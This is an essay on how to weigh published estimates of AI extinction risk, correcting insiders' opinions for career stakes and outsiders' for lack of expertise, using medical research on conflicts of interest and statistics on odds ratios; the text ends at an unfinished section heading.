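# Weighing opinions on AI risk: correcting for career stakes and for lack of expertise

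## Experts with a stake and commentators without expertise

Researchers, executives and public figures have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or do it some comparable and lasting harm. People in the field call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists estimates from named individuals that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past frequency to consult, and few readers can judge the technical arguments for themselves. Most people therefore have to decide whom to believe.

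People who offer opinions on AI risk tend to have either a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. A conflict of interest is a personal stake that could influence a judgement, whether or not it does. Insiders, whose income, career or standing depends on developing AI, know the technology but have this conflict. Outsiders speak publicly on AI risk without technical training in AI. Many of them have nothing to gain from either answer, but many are also poorly placed to know which is right.

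The mathematician Terence Tao's case illustrates the "whether or not" in that definition. In September 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) announced that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences had written to its president to say how worried people should be about the speed of AI development. Tao published the announcement on his blog and supports the letter, but his work with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign it, whether or not that work affected his opinion.

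Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and has since founded a company, AMI Labs. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the risk as under 0.01%. It lists 10%, at least a thousand times as high, for Vitalik Buterin, who is famous as a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. LeCun knows far more about neural networks than Buterin does, but his company also gives him a stake in the question.

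The expert with a stake can also be the one who is worried, while the commentator without expertise is relaxed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate and the reaction of a Pentagon official, who dismissed such warnings as a "doom loop". In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026), a journalist who is open about not being an AI researcher, argues for the same relaxed view. He argues mainly that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence.

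The reader needs one rule that applies to all four people. A reader who discounts LeCun because of his company but defers to Hubinger because of his expertise, or does the reverse, is using two rules and choosing between them based on which conclusion they prefer.

### Bias and noise

One such rule comes from treating an opinion as a reading from an instrument. The target is the probability that the available evidence warrants, and a reading can miss it in two ways:

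*stated estimate = warranted probability + bias + noise*

A stake produces bias, an error that pushes a whole group's answers in one direction, because people who share the stake feel the same pull. The error is like that of a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight. Missing expertise mainly produces noise, where some individual answers are too high and others too low, because someone who cannot evaluate the arguments may reach almost any conclusion.

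The two errors behave differently as more people answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence warrants a probability of 15%. Insiders answer 5 percentage points too low on average, and a typical insider lands 4 points from the insiders' own average. Outsiders are right on average, but a typical outsider is 12 points off. The typical error of an average over *n* people is the square root of (bias² + scatter²/*n*), which gives:

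| People asked | Typical error of insiders' average | Typical error of outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 points | 12.0 points |
| 4 | 5.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 16 | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |

One insider is much more accurate than one outsider. With six or more people in each group, the outsiders' average is more accurate, and adding more insiders never brings their error below 5 points. But if someone can discover the 5-point bias and add it back, the insiders are more accurate at every group size, with a typical error of 4 points for one person and 0.4 for a hundred.

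We can correct a biased estimate by shifting it and a noisy one by giving it less weight. With the same invented figures, if one insider says 8% and one outsider says 30%, correcting for bias raises the insider's estimate to 13%. Statisticians weight unbiased estimates by one over the square of their scatter, which is 1/16 for the insider and 1/144 for the outsider. The insider therefore gets nine times the weight, and the weighted average is 14.7%. A plain average of the two original estimates would be 19%. Excluding the insider for having a stake would leave 30%, and excluding the outsider for lacking expertise would leave 8%.

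Outsiders pose a further problem because listeners often weigh an opinion by how sure the speaker sounds. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes experts who judge questions outside their own field as often highly confident despite lacking the relevant competence. Someone who claims to be 95% sure of many things but is right about 70% of them is overconfident, and listeners should weigh their claims by the 70%. Some outsiders state their uncertainty, so readers do not have to correct for overconfidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

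One person's testimony can also deserve more weight on some questions than on others, because people know more about some questions than others. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years before he resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at those companies think, but considers other parts of his warning speculative or outside his expertise.

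Noise cancels out only when people make their mistakes independently. Gowers says that his own thoughts on the subject are likely to be standard ones that many others have had. If a thousand commentators have taken their view from the same book and the book is wrong, their shared mistake is a bias, and their opinions together count for little more than one. Selection can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed somewhat and AI had progressed for two years between the polls, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, and a larger audience would not have corrected for that.

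The researchers' average of 16.2% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey large enough to leave little random error. The 1,321 answers had a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of 23 points. Dividing that by the square root of 1,321 gives 0.6, so scatter alone would put the average within about 1.2 points of the result if every such researcher answered. But if AI researchers as a group lean in one direction, the 16.2% includes all of that lean.

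Some critics think weighing these estimates is hopeless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) a hunch expressed as a percentage and argues that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, partly agrees. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that he puts the risk at 10–20% but describes any such estimate as a wild guess.

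The objection is right that if the answers had no connection with the evidence, their average would have none either, because averaging removes scatter but cannot create information. It is less clear that the answers have no such connection. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting and that small changes of wording move their answers, but they point out that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings. Nobody can check whether that carries over to an event without precedent. The objection also applies equally to LeCun's near-zero estimate, and a reader who ignores every estimate will still act as if the risk were some size. The sensible response is to take a rough magnitude from the opinions, with a wide margin of error, and to distrust anything more precise.

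### Odds, log odds and ratios

The example above shifted an estimate by adding percentage points, which works badly near 0% and 100%. Subtracting 5 points from an estimate of 3% gives a negative probability, and going from 1% to 6% is a far bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 55%.

Odds avoid both problems. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1−*p*). A probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 5% has log odds of ln(1/19), or −2.94, while 50% has log odds of 0 and 95% has log odds of +2.94. Log odds can take any value, so shifting them never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%.

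Medical studies of conflicts of interest report their results as relative risks or odds ratios. Suppose that 60 of 100 company-funded trials favour a drug, against 40 of 100 independent trials. The relative risk compares how common the outcome is in each group, so it is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides the odds in the first group (60 to 40, or 1.5) by the odds in the second (40 to 60, or about 0.67), which gives 2.25. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a relative risk would think the effect much larger than it is. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If it occurs in 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.11.

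An odds ratio works better than a relative risk across different starting probabilities. A relative risk of 1.5 applied to a probability of 80% gives 120%, which is meaningless. Multiplying the odds adds a fixed amount to the log odds. An odds ratio of 2 adds ln 2, or 0.69, so it moves an estimate of 5% from −2.94 to −2.25 in log odds, which is a probability of 9.5%, and it moves an estimate of 50% to 67%. Applying the same odds ratio to every estimate still assumes that the bias has the same size in log odds at every starting point.

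### Optimism about what, and risk of what

"AI optimist" can mean someone who expects AI to be safe or someone who expects it to improve fast, and a person can hold either belief without the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very fast progress. Franzen cites an essay in which Amodei wrote that AI could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Yet he has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%. The opposite combination, expecting slower progress and worrying little about safety, is also common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. He found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

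For the purpose of correcting risk estimates, insider optimism means that insiders tend to state a lower risk than the evidence warrants. A company founder might gain from exaggerating how fast the technology is improving, but that would be a separate bias and need its own correction. Hopes about timing are different from both biases. For example, Field also asked when people *should* build AGI, and the answer "as fast as possible" expresses a wish about the date rather than a prediction.

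"AI risk" also needs a clear definition. In the surveys it usually means, in Grace and colleagues' wording, human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Individuals who volunteer a p(doom) often mean something else. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Amodei's 10–25%, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes from a podcast, was his chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization, and it included harm done by people, organizations and states. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of every human being within ten years. Amodei could accept that figure without changing his own, since his already counts catastrophes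 that kill everyone. Part of the spread between public estimates therefore exists because people are estimating different things, and it would be a mistake to correct that part for bias.

### The steps of the task

A reader needs six steps to turn such opinions into an estimate. They come in this order because nobody can correct a survey without knowing the size and direction of its bias.

1. Find the size of the bias. Medical researchers have compared the conclusions of people with and without a financial stake, and their results give a figure to start from.
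2. Find its direction. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, and Shendruk suspects that someone benefits when insiders warn of extinction. If a stake pushes Hubinger's answer down, his 10% should go up. If his career in safety research pushes it up, the 10% should come down.
3. Work out what knowledge the question calls for and who has it. This sets the weights.
4. Read the surveys for what they asked, whom they asked and who declined to answer.
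5. Correct the answers of each group with a stake by shifting them in log odds.
6. Combine the corrected answers, giving less weight to people who know less about the question.

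## What conflicts of interest do to conclusions in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how a stake affects people's conclusions. Companies, governments and universities all pay for research on the same kinds of drug, journals ask authors to disclose their financial ties, and most papers end with a verdict that a reader can class as favourable to the drug or not. Researchers can therefore compare how often people with and without a stake reach favourable verdicts, but nobody has a comparable record for AI risk.

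The figures are for groups, so they cannot show whether company money changed a particular author's conclusion. If authors with company money reach favourable conclusions more often, some of them would have reached the same conclusion without it.

### Company-funded trials

The largest count comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review separates a study's results, such as whether patients did better on the drug than on the treatment it was compared with, from its conclusions, which are what the researchers wrote about those results.

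Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. Sponsored studies' conclusions were favourable 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For results about harms the ratio was 1.37, but it was based on only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 includes effects in either direction. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of their evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

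The figure for results has barely changed since the previous version of the review. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of that version for doctors, gives a relative risk of 1.24, from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found a larger effect, but the difference is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, because its figure of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) is an odds ratio. If half of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that 80% of sponsored studies are, which is a relative risk of 1.6.

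To turn any of these ratios into a percentage, a reader needs to know how often studies come out favourable when nobody has a stake. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) provides a usable figure. Ahn and colleagues took a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013 and searched for payments, shares, patents and jobs that connected the first and last authors to the drug's manufacturer. Outcomes were positive in 33 of the 63 trials whose lead authors had no such tie (52%) and in 103 of the 132 trials with a tie (78%). Starting from 52%, a relative risk of 1.27 would raise the share of favourable results to about two thirds. The 52% is an imperfect baseline because roughly a third of the 63 trials had company funding for the trial itself, going by the percentages that Ahn and colleagues give.

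They were mainly interested in personal ties, which earlier research had rarely separated from company funding of the trial. After adjusting for who funded the trial, they found that the odds of a positive outcome were 3.57 times as high (1.7 to 7.7) when an investigator had a personal tie. The ratio was 3.37 when they also adjusted for sample size, trial phase, type of comparison and several other features. An investigator's own fees and shares seem to matter a good deal, even apart from the company's funding of the trial.

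There are reasons not to rely on that number. In the same adjusted analysis, as Applied Clinical Trials reports, company funding itself had no association with favourable results, which is odd because the Cochrane review found one across dozens of papers. Funding and personal ties are also hard to separate, since 84% of the company-funded trials had lead authors with ties, against 31% of the rest. In *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, Lundh and Bero (2017) attribute the conflicting results of earlier research on authors' ties to this overlap. Some samples show no association. For example, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

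Checking the studies' methods would not have revealed the difference that Lundh and colleagues found. They compared the studies on standard measures of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments by a properly random method, hid the assignments, followed patients up and reported every planned outcome. Company-sponsored studies did no worse on any of these. They did better on blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who gets which treatment), with a relative risk of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) for a satisfactory score. A reader who judged the studies by their methods would therefore have trusted the company-sponsored ones slightly more. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* reports a similar result from 13 older studies, none of which found company-funded research to be of poorer quality.

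Part of the difference comes from how researchers write up their results. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) from six papers. Hypothetically, if conclusions matched results in 90% of independent papers, they would match in about 75% of company-sponsored ones. This finding bears more directly on AI risk than the findings about results do, because it concerns how people interpret evidence.

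### Advice, votes and editorials

Someone who gives an opinion on AI risk is interpreting evidence collected mostly by other people, as doctors do when they write treatment guidelines or editorials. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies of such documents: clinical guidelines, reports of committees that advise regulators, opinion pieces such as editorials and letters, and narrative reviews, which survey a literature without a systematic search.

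Authors with financial conflicts recommended the drug or device more often in all four kinds of document. The relative risk was 1.20 for committee reports and for narrative reviews, 1.26 for guidelines and 2.62 for opinion pieces. Because the samples were small, each confidence interval included 1. Combining all four kinds gave a relative risk of 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44), but Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine them only after analysing them separately.

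They also report a "number needed to read", which is how many documents with conflicts someone would have to read, in place of documents without, to meet one extra favourable recommendation. It is 7.1 for all the documents together and 2.3 for opinion pieces. One divided by this number is the difference between the shares of documents with and without conflicts that were favourable, which lets readers work back to each share. Overall, about 68% of documents with conflicts were favourable, compared with about 54% of those without. For opinion pieces, the shares were about 70% and 27%. The overall share of 54% for documents without conflicts is close to the 52% from Ahn and colleagues' trials, which is some reassurance that a starting share of about half is reasonable.

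It makes sense that opinion pieces show the largest gap. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that conflicted authors cite and interpret the literature selectively, and that they have more room to do so in an editorial than in a guideline with standardised methods or a refereed review. If that is right, the gap for opinions about AI risk ought to be towards the upper end of the range, since few subjects leave an author more room to be selective. But the estimate for opinion pieces comes from 284 pieces in four studies whose results varied considerably, and its interval of 0.91 to 7.55 is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

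Fifteen of the 21 studies were also open to confounding, because the documents they compared could have differed in ways other than their authors' conflicts. Some, for instance, compared editorials about different cancer drugs. Confounding could have made the measured effect too large or too small, but another weakness probably made it too small. Eleven studies relied entirely on disclosed conflicts, so any author who did not disclose a payment went into the comparison group. Ahn and colleagues' online search found 34 investigators with ties they had not declared, in addition to 197 who had declared theirs.

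The closest medical equivalent to a survey answer is an expert's vote on a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee. These committees of outside experts advise the FDA on whether to approve drugs, and each member votes on set questions. Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled three studies with 17,816 such votes and found that members with a financial conflict voted for approval 1.14 times as often as members without one (1.07 to 1.21). This is the smallest and most precise effect in their review.

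The kind of financial tie may matter a great deal. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49 (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). For members with interests in both that company and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16 (p = 0.48). For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, it was 4.97 (p = 0.005).

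An odds ratio of 1.49 is compatible with the pooled relative risk of 1.14, though it sounds bigger. If 65% of members without ties vote for approval, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that 73% of members with ties do, a relative risk of 1.13. The two studies probably include many of the same votes, so they do not count as separate confirmations.

Pham-Kanter concludes that members with ties to competing firms show no bias towards the company seeking approval, but the data do not establish that opposing interests cancel in this way. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.75 for the odds ratio of 1.16. Since 1.49 is well within that interval, the members with several ties may have been just as biased as the others. Even if the cancelling is real, it would apply only in part to AI, where many researchers have worked for several rival laboratories. The FDA's committees were judging one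 firm's product, whereas a researcher with shares in two rival laboratories has no reason to favour one over the other but still gains if the public thinks AI as a whole is safe.

A study of FDA committees by other researchers, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's own narrow measure of a conflict. With a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained their votes better than their finances did. The sign of the effect changes with the definition of a conflict, which is a good reason to treat 1.14 as uncertain, however narrow its interval.

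The FDA also keeps people with the strongest conflicts of interest off its committees, and it tightened its criteria in 2008. Nejstgaard and colleagues note that the only study limited to the years after that change found a weaker association than the others. A cardiologist who once gave a paid talk has much less at stake than an AI researcher whose salary, shares and reputation all depend on one company, so conflicts may affect AI insiders more than they affect FDA advisers. However, Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference in effect between types or degrees of financial conflict, although they had too little data to detect one reliably.

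### Better drugs or biased authors

The choice of which drugs to test could also explain all of these comparisons, even if nobody is biased. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a sensible company tests only the drugs it expects to work. If governments and universities test a more mixed set, company trials will have better results even when everyone reports them honestly.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested whether funding affects a trial's results by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs that had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor's maker, Wyeth, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials that had other funding. Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show the same pattern.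 In trials with a sponsor's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was 2 points in trials without a sponsor's involvement.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug beat the weakest treatment in its trial by 0.17 standard deviations more when its manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Drugs came out best in their trials 39% of the time on average, and a drug was 28 percentage points more likely to do so when its manufacturer was involved. The 0.17 difference fell only to 0.14 when she allowed for the possibility that manufacturers run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when lucky results are more common.

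She also confirmed that the rival explanation is partly true, since firms fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do. Firms also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of company trials with other trials, like those Lundh and colleagues pooled, mix both of these differences with the effect of sponsorship on a given drug's results. Part of the 1.27 probably reflects better drugs, but Oostrom's result makes it unlikely that all of it does.

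In a secondary result, she found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations when she compared company-funded trials with trials that had no commercial sponsor, and 0.25 when every trial had company funding and only the company varied. In the second comparison, each firm biases results towards its own drug, so the gap combines two biases. A gap between AI developers and people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous would likewise overstate the bias of either group alone.

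The evidence is weaker against another version of the rival explanation, that companies choose people who already favour their drugs. A company looking for a consultant has good reason to approach a doctor who admires its drug. On this explanation, the doctor would have written a favourable editorial or voted for approval without the fee. Pham-Kanter's largest effect, for members of a company's own advisory board, is the most open to this reading, because companies choose their boards. Oostrom's method controls for the drug but not for the person. Settling the matter would require assigning conflicts of interest at random, which Nejstgaard and colleagues point out is not possible for the documents they studied.

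Some evidence does point to influence. In a 2002 survey that Ahn and colleagues cite, 15.5% of 3,247 scientists with connections to the US National Institutes of Health admitted to changing the design, methods or results of a study under pressure from a funding source. Prior agreement with the funder can't fully explain those changes. Drug quality also doesn't easily explain why conclusions match results less closely in company-sponsored papers. A better drug should produce better results, but an honest author's conclusions would still match them.

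Whether to correct doctors' favourable opinions of a drug depends on why they hold them. If companies hire doctors who were already too enthusiastic, those doctors are biased as a group, and the same correction applies as if the money had caused the bias. But if the doctors are enthusiastic because they have prescribed the drug for years and seen it work, their favourable votes are evidence about the drug, and correcting them would throw that evidence away. The finding that expertise predicts FDA votes better than finances do leaves that possibility open. People who join AI companies may likewise have been the least worried to begin with, for good or bad reasons. The medical ratios are therefore best read as an upper estimate of the error among people with a comparable stake, because some of the gap may reflect knowledge.

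### How a stake could reach a bare opinion

A drug company can influence a paper at many points between choosing a drug and publishing a conclusion, but someone who only states a probability of catastrophe has few such opportunities. Whether the medical figures apply to opinions on AI risk therefore depends on which mechanisms produced them.

The earliest point at which bias can enter a study is the choice of what to compare. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* lists the choice of an inappropriate comparator as one explanation for its results, and Oostrom's finding that firms pick weaker competitors supports this explanation. Someone being interviewed can do something similar by answering an easier question than the one asked, such as whether today's chatbots are dangerous. A survey with fixed wording largely prevents this.

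Sponsorship may also affect how a trial is run, including the dose, the length and the choice of patients, none of which has a counterpart in a stated opinion. Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar on the features she could observe. Those features accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%, and unrecorded features may matter too.

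Selective publication turned out to be the main cause of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom found that good results made a sponsored trial much more likely to be published, while results made little difference for unsponsored trials. Of 163 eligible antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, her data contained results for only 23%. To estimate how much the missing trials matter, she assumed that they resemble the unpublished trials whose results were known. Adding only those known unpublished trials reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Assuming that each of them represented four trials reduced it by about half, and assuming that every trial in the sample was one of four reduced it by about 90%. These estimates have large margins of error, but they are consistent with her finding that the sponsorship effect fell after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers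 to register a trial before enrolling patients.

Selective publication cannot bias an individual's honest opinion about AI risk, because a person doesn't hold several opinions and report only one. It can bias a collection of opinions, if a company allows only its contented staff to give interviews or if worried employees decline to fill in a questionnaire. That calls for a different remedy, which is to find out whose opinions are missing. If Oostrom is right about how much selective publication contributes to the effect of funding on trial results, most of that effect should not carry over to an individual's opinion.

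Medicine's evidence on how conflicts of interest affect interpretation does carry over to AI risk. The research that comes closest to isolating this effect looks at systematic reviews, whose authors search for every study on a question and combine the results by explicit rules. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, examined nine studies covering 998 of these reviews, nearly all about drugs. Reviews with and without financial conflicts gave similar estimates of how well treatments worked and had statistically favourable results about equally often. Yet reviews with conflicts drew favourable conclusions 1.96 times as often (1.23 to 3.13), so their authors interpreted similar results more favourably.

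*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports an extreme case from research on diet drinks. Three of the four reviews of artificial sweeteners with funding from the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry funding. High risk of bias was about equally common in both groups, at three of four and 20 of 23. Four reviews are far too few to measure the effect, but they fit the familiar pattern in which findings differ and a check of methods does not pick up the difference. Conflicts seem to have a similar effect in nutrition research as a whole. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a review of that field with a relative risk of 1.31 (0.99 to 1.72) for favourable conclusions, so the effect is probably not limited to drug companies.

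People can also deliberately shade an opinion, perhaps more easily than a trial result. A scientist who changes a trial's results leaves records that someone may check, but nobody can check whether a person who puts the risk at 5% privately believes it is 15%. Disclosing a conflict may not help. Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which bias increased after disclosure, and they suggest that advisers who have given a warning can feel licensed to shade their advice. An executive who mentions a shareholding gives the audience useful information but does not become more impartial.

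The medical findings on conclusions, editorials and votes are therefore the right ones to apply to AI risk. The findings on trial results are better supported, but they mostly measure things that a person giving an opinion cannot do.

### Stakes that are not payments

Few people in AI receive a fee for holding a particular view of the risk. More often, changing their view would be awkward for their career in the field. Medical researchers have studied this kind of stake much less than financial stakes.

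Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one eligible study of non-financial interests, by Susan Norris and colleagues, on guidelines for breast cancer screening. Radiologists read the scans, so routine screening brings their specialty work and standing. Guideline panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as panels without one. The number needed to read of 2.1 implies that about 91% of panels with a radiologist recommended it, compared with 43% of those without. That would be a larger effect than most of the financial ones, but it comes from only 12 guidelines, and the interval of 0.92 to 4.77 is consistent with no effect. The gap could also reflect radiologists' greater knowledge of what scans detect rather than their interests. Nejstgaard and colleagues conclude that it is still uncertain whether non-financial interests influence recommendations.

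They also doubt that this example is free of money, since radiologists often earn part of their salary from screening. Most AI researchers likewise earn their income from a field that would shrink if governments decided it was too dangerous, so calling their interest "non-financial" would be misleading. A financial stake can also be less direct. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) looked at members of FDA committees who speak for patients and consumers. Some are active in advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. These members may receive nothing themselves, but their organisations depend on the industry whose products they are judging.

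Authorities disagree about what counts as a conflict of interest. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline for planning trials, includes academic commitments, personal relationships, and political or religious affiliations with advocacy positions among non-financial conflicts. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on how the FDA should run its committees, separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", which it defines as a member's excessive conviction about a matter before the committee. Nejstgaard and colleagues left beliefs and personal experiences out of their review. They argue that labelling beliefs and schools of thought as conflicts is problematic because every researcher has intellectual preconceptions.

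The case for the broad view is that people do defend positions they have built their careers on. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of one panel's work on Lyme disease, lists career advancement among the interests that can distort guidelines, and gives the example of panel members who cite their own research and so improve their chances of future funding. It also quotes a report on researchers who have staked their careers on a theory and "are likely to resist accepting" that there is nothing to find in their whole field. But the critique itself takes a side in a bitter dispute, which illustrates the trouble with the broad view. It lets anyone with a firm opinion accuse anyone else with a firm opinion of having a conflict.

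A person has a conflict of interest when they would lose income, position or standing by changing their mind. Believing that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, is not enough, because then everyone with an opinion would have a conflict. A professor with tenure in another subject who worries about AI would lose little by ceasing to worry. The director of an institute that exists to reduce the danger would lose a great deal, and so would the founder of an AI company who started to worry. The screening study is too small to show whether stakes of this kind have as much effect as payments. Treating them as about equal is an assumption, but it applies the same rule to both sides.

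### The effects side by side

The table below orders the findings by how closely they resemble an expert giving an opinion. An FDA adviser's vote comes first because it is one person's answer to a set question, as in a survey. Editorials resemble the interviews and essays in which public figures discuss AI risk, and trials come last. RR stands for relative risk and OR for odds ratio. The shares for documents are approximate, calculated from the numbers needed to read.

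The combined figure of 1.26, from a starting share of 54%, is the most useful single result for opinions in general, because it covers documents that interpret evidence and its interval excludes 1. The effect could be smaller when people answer a fixed question, as in the votes, and much larger when they choose their own words, as in the editorials.

| What researchers compared | Source | Effect of a stake (95% interval) | Favourable without and with a stake |
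|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisers' votes, any financial conflict | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) | not available |
| FDA advisers' votes, ties only to the company seeking approval | Pham-Kanter | OR 1.49 (p = 0.03) | not available |
| FDA advisers' votes, ties to that company and its competitors | Pham-Kanter | OR 1.16 (p = 0.48) | not available |
| Opinion pieces | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) | 27% and 70% |
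| Narrative reviews | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) | 60% and 72% |
| Advisory committee reports | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) | 65% and 78% |
| Clinical guidelines, financial conflicts | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) | 42% and 53% |
| Opinion pieces, reviews, committee reports and guidelines combined | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) | 54% and 68% |
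| Screening guidelines, radiologist on the panel | Nejstgaard and colleagues | RR 2.10 (0.92 to 4.77) | 43% and 91% |
| Conclusions of systematic reviews | Hansen and colleagues | RR 1.96 (1.23 to 3.13) | not available |
| Conclusions of drug and device studies | Lundh and colleagues | RR 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | not available |
| Trial outcomes, investigators' personal ties | Ahn and colleagues | OR 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7), adjusted for funding | 52% and 78%, unadjusted |
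| Efficacy results of drug and device studies | Lundh and colleagues | RR 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | not available |
| Measured efficacy of the same drugs under different funders | Oostrom | 0.17 standard deviations, on an average of 0.35 | does not apply |

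## Which way career stakes push opinions about AI risk

A drug company wants its drug to look good, so a researcher it funds has an obvious reason to be favourable. An AI company's interests are more mixed, because it wants regulators and customers to think its models are safe but investors to think they are powerful, and a very powerful model is easier to imagine as dangerous.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own research show both interests. In August it told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it called exceeding a factor of 2 plausible. By early November it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which Mowshowitz (2026),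 in *AI #193*, found "highly scary". Real progress between August and November could explain part of the change, but Anthropic also made the stronger claim to people deciding whether to buy shares, after giving the more modest one to readers concerned with safety.

### Staff with shares

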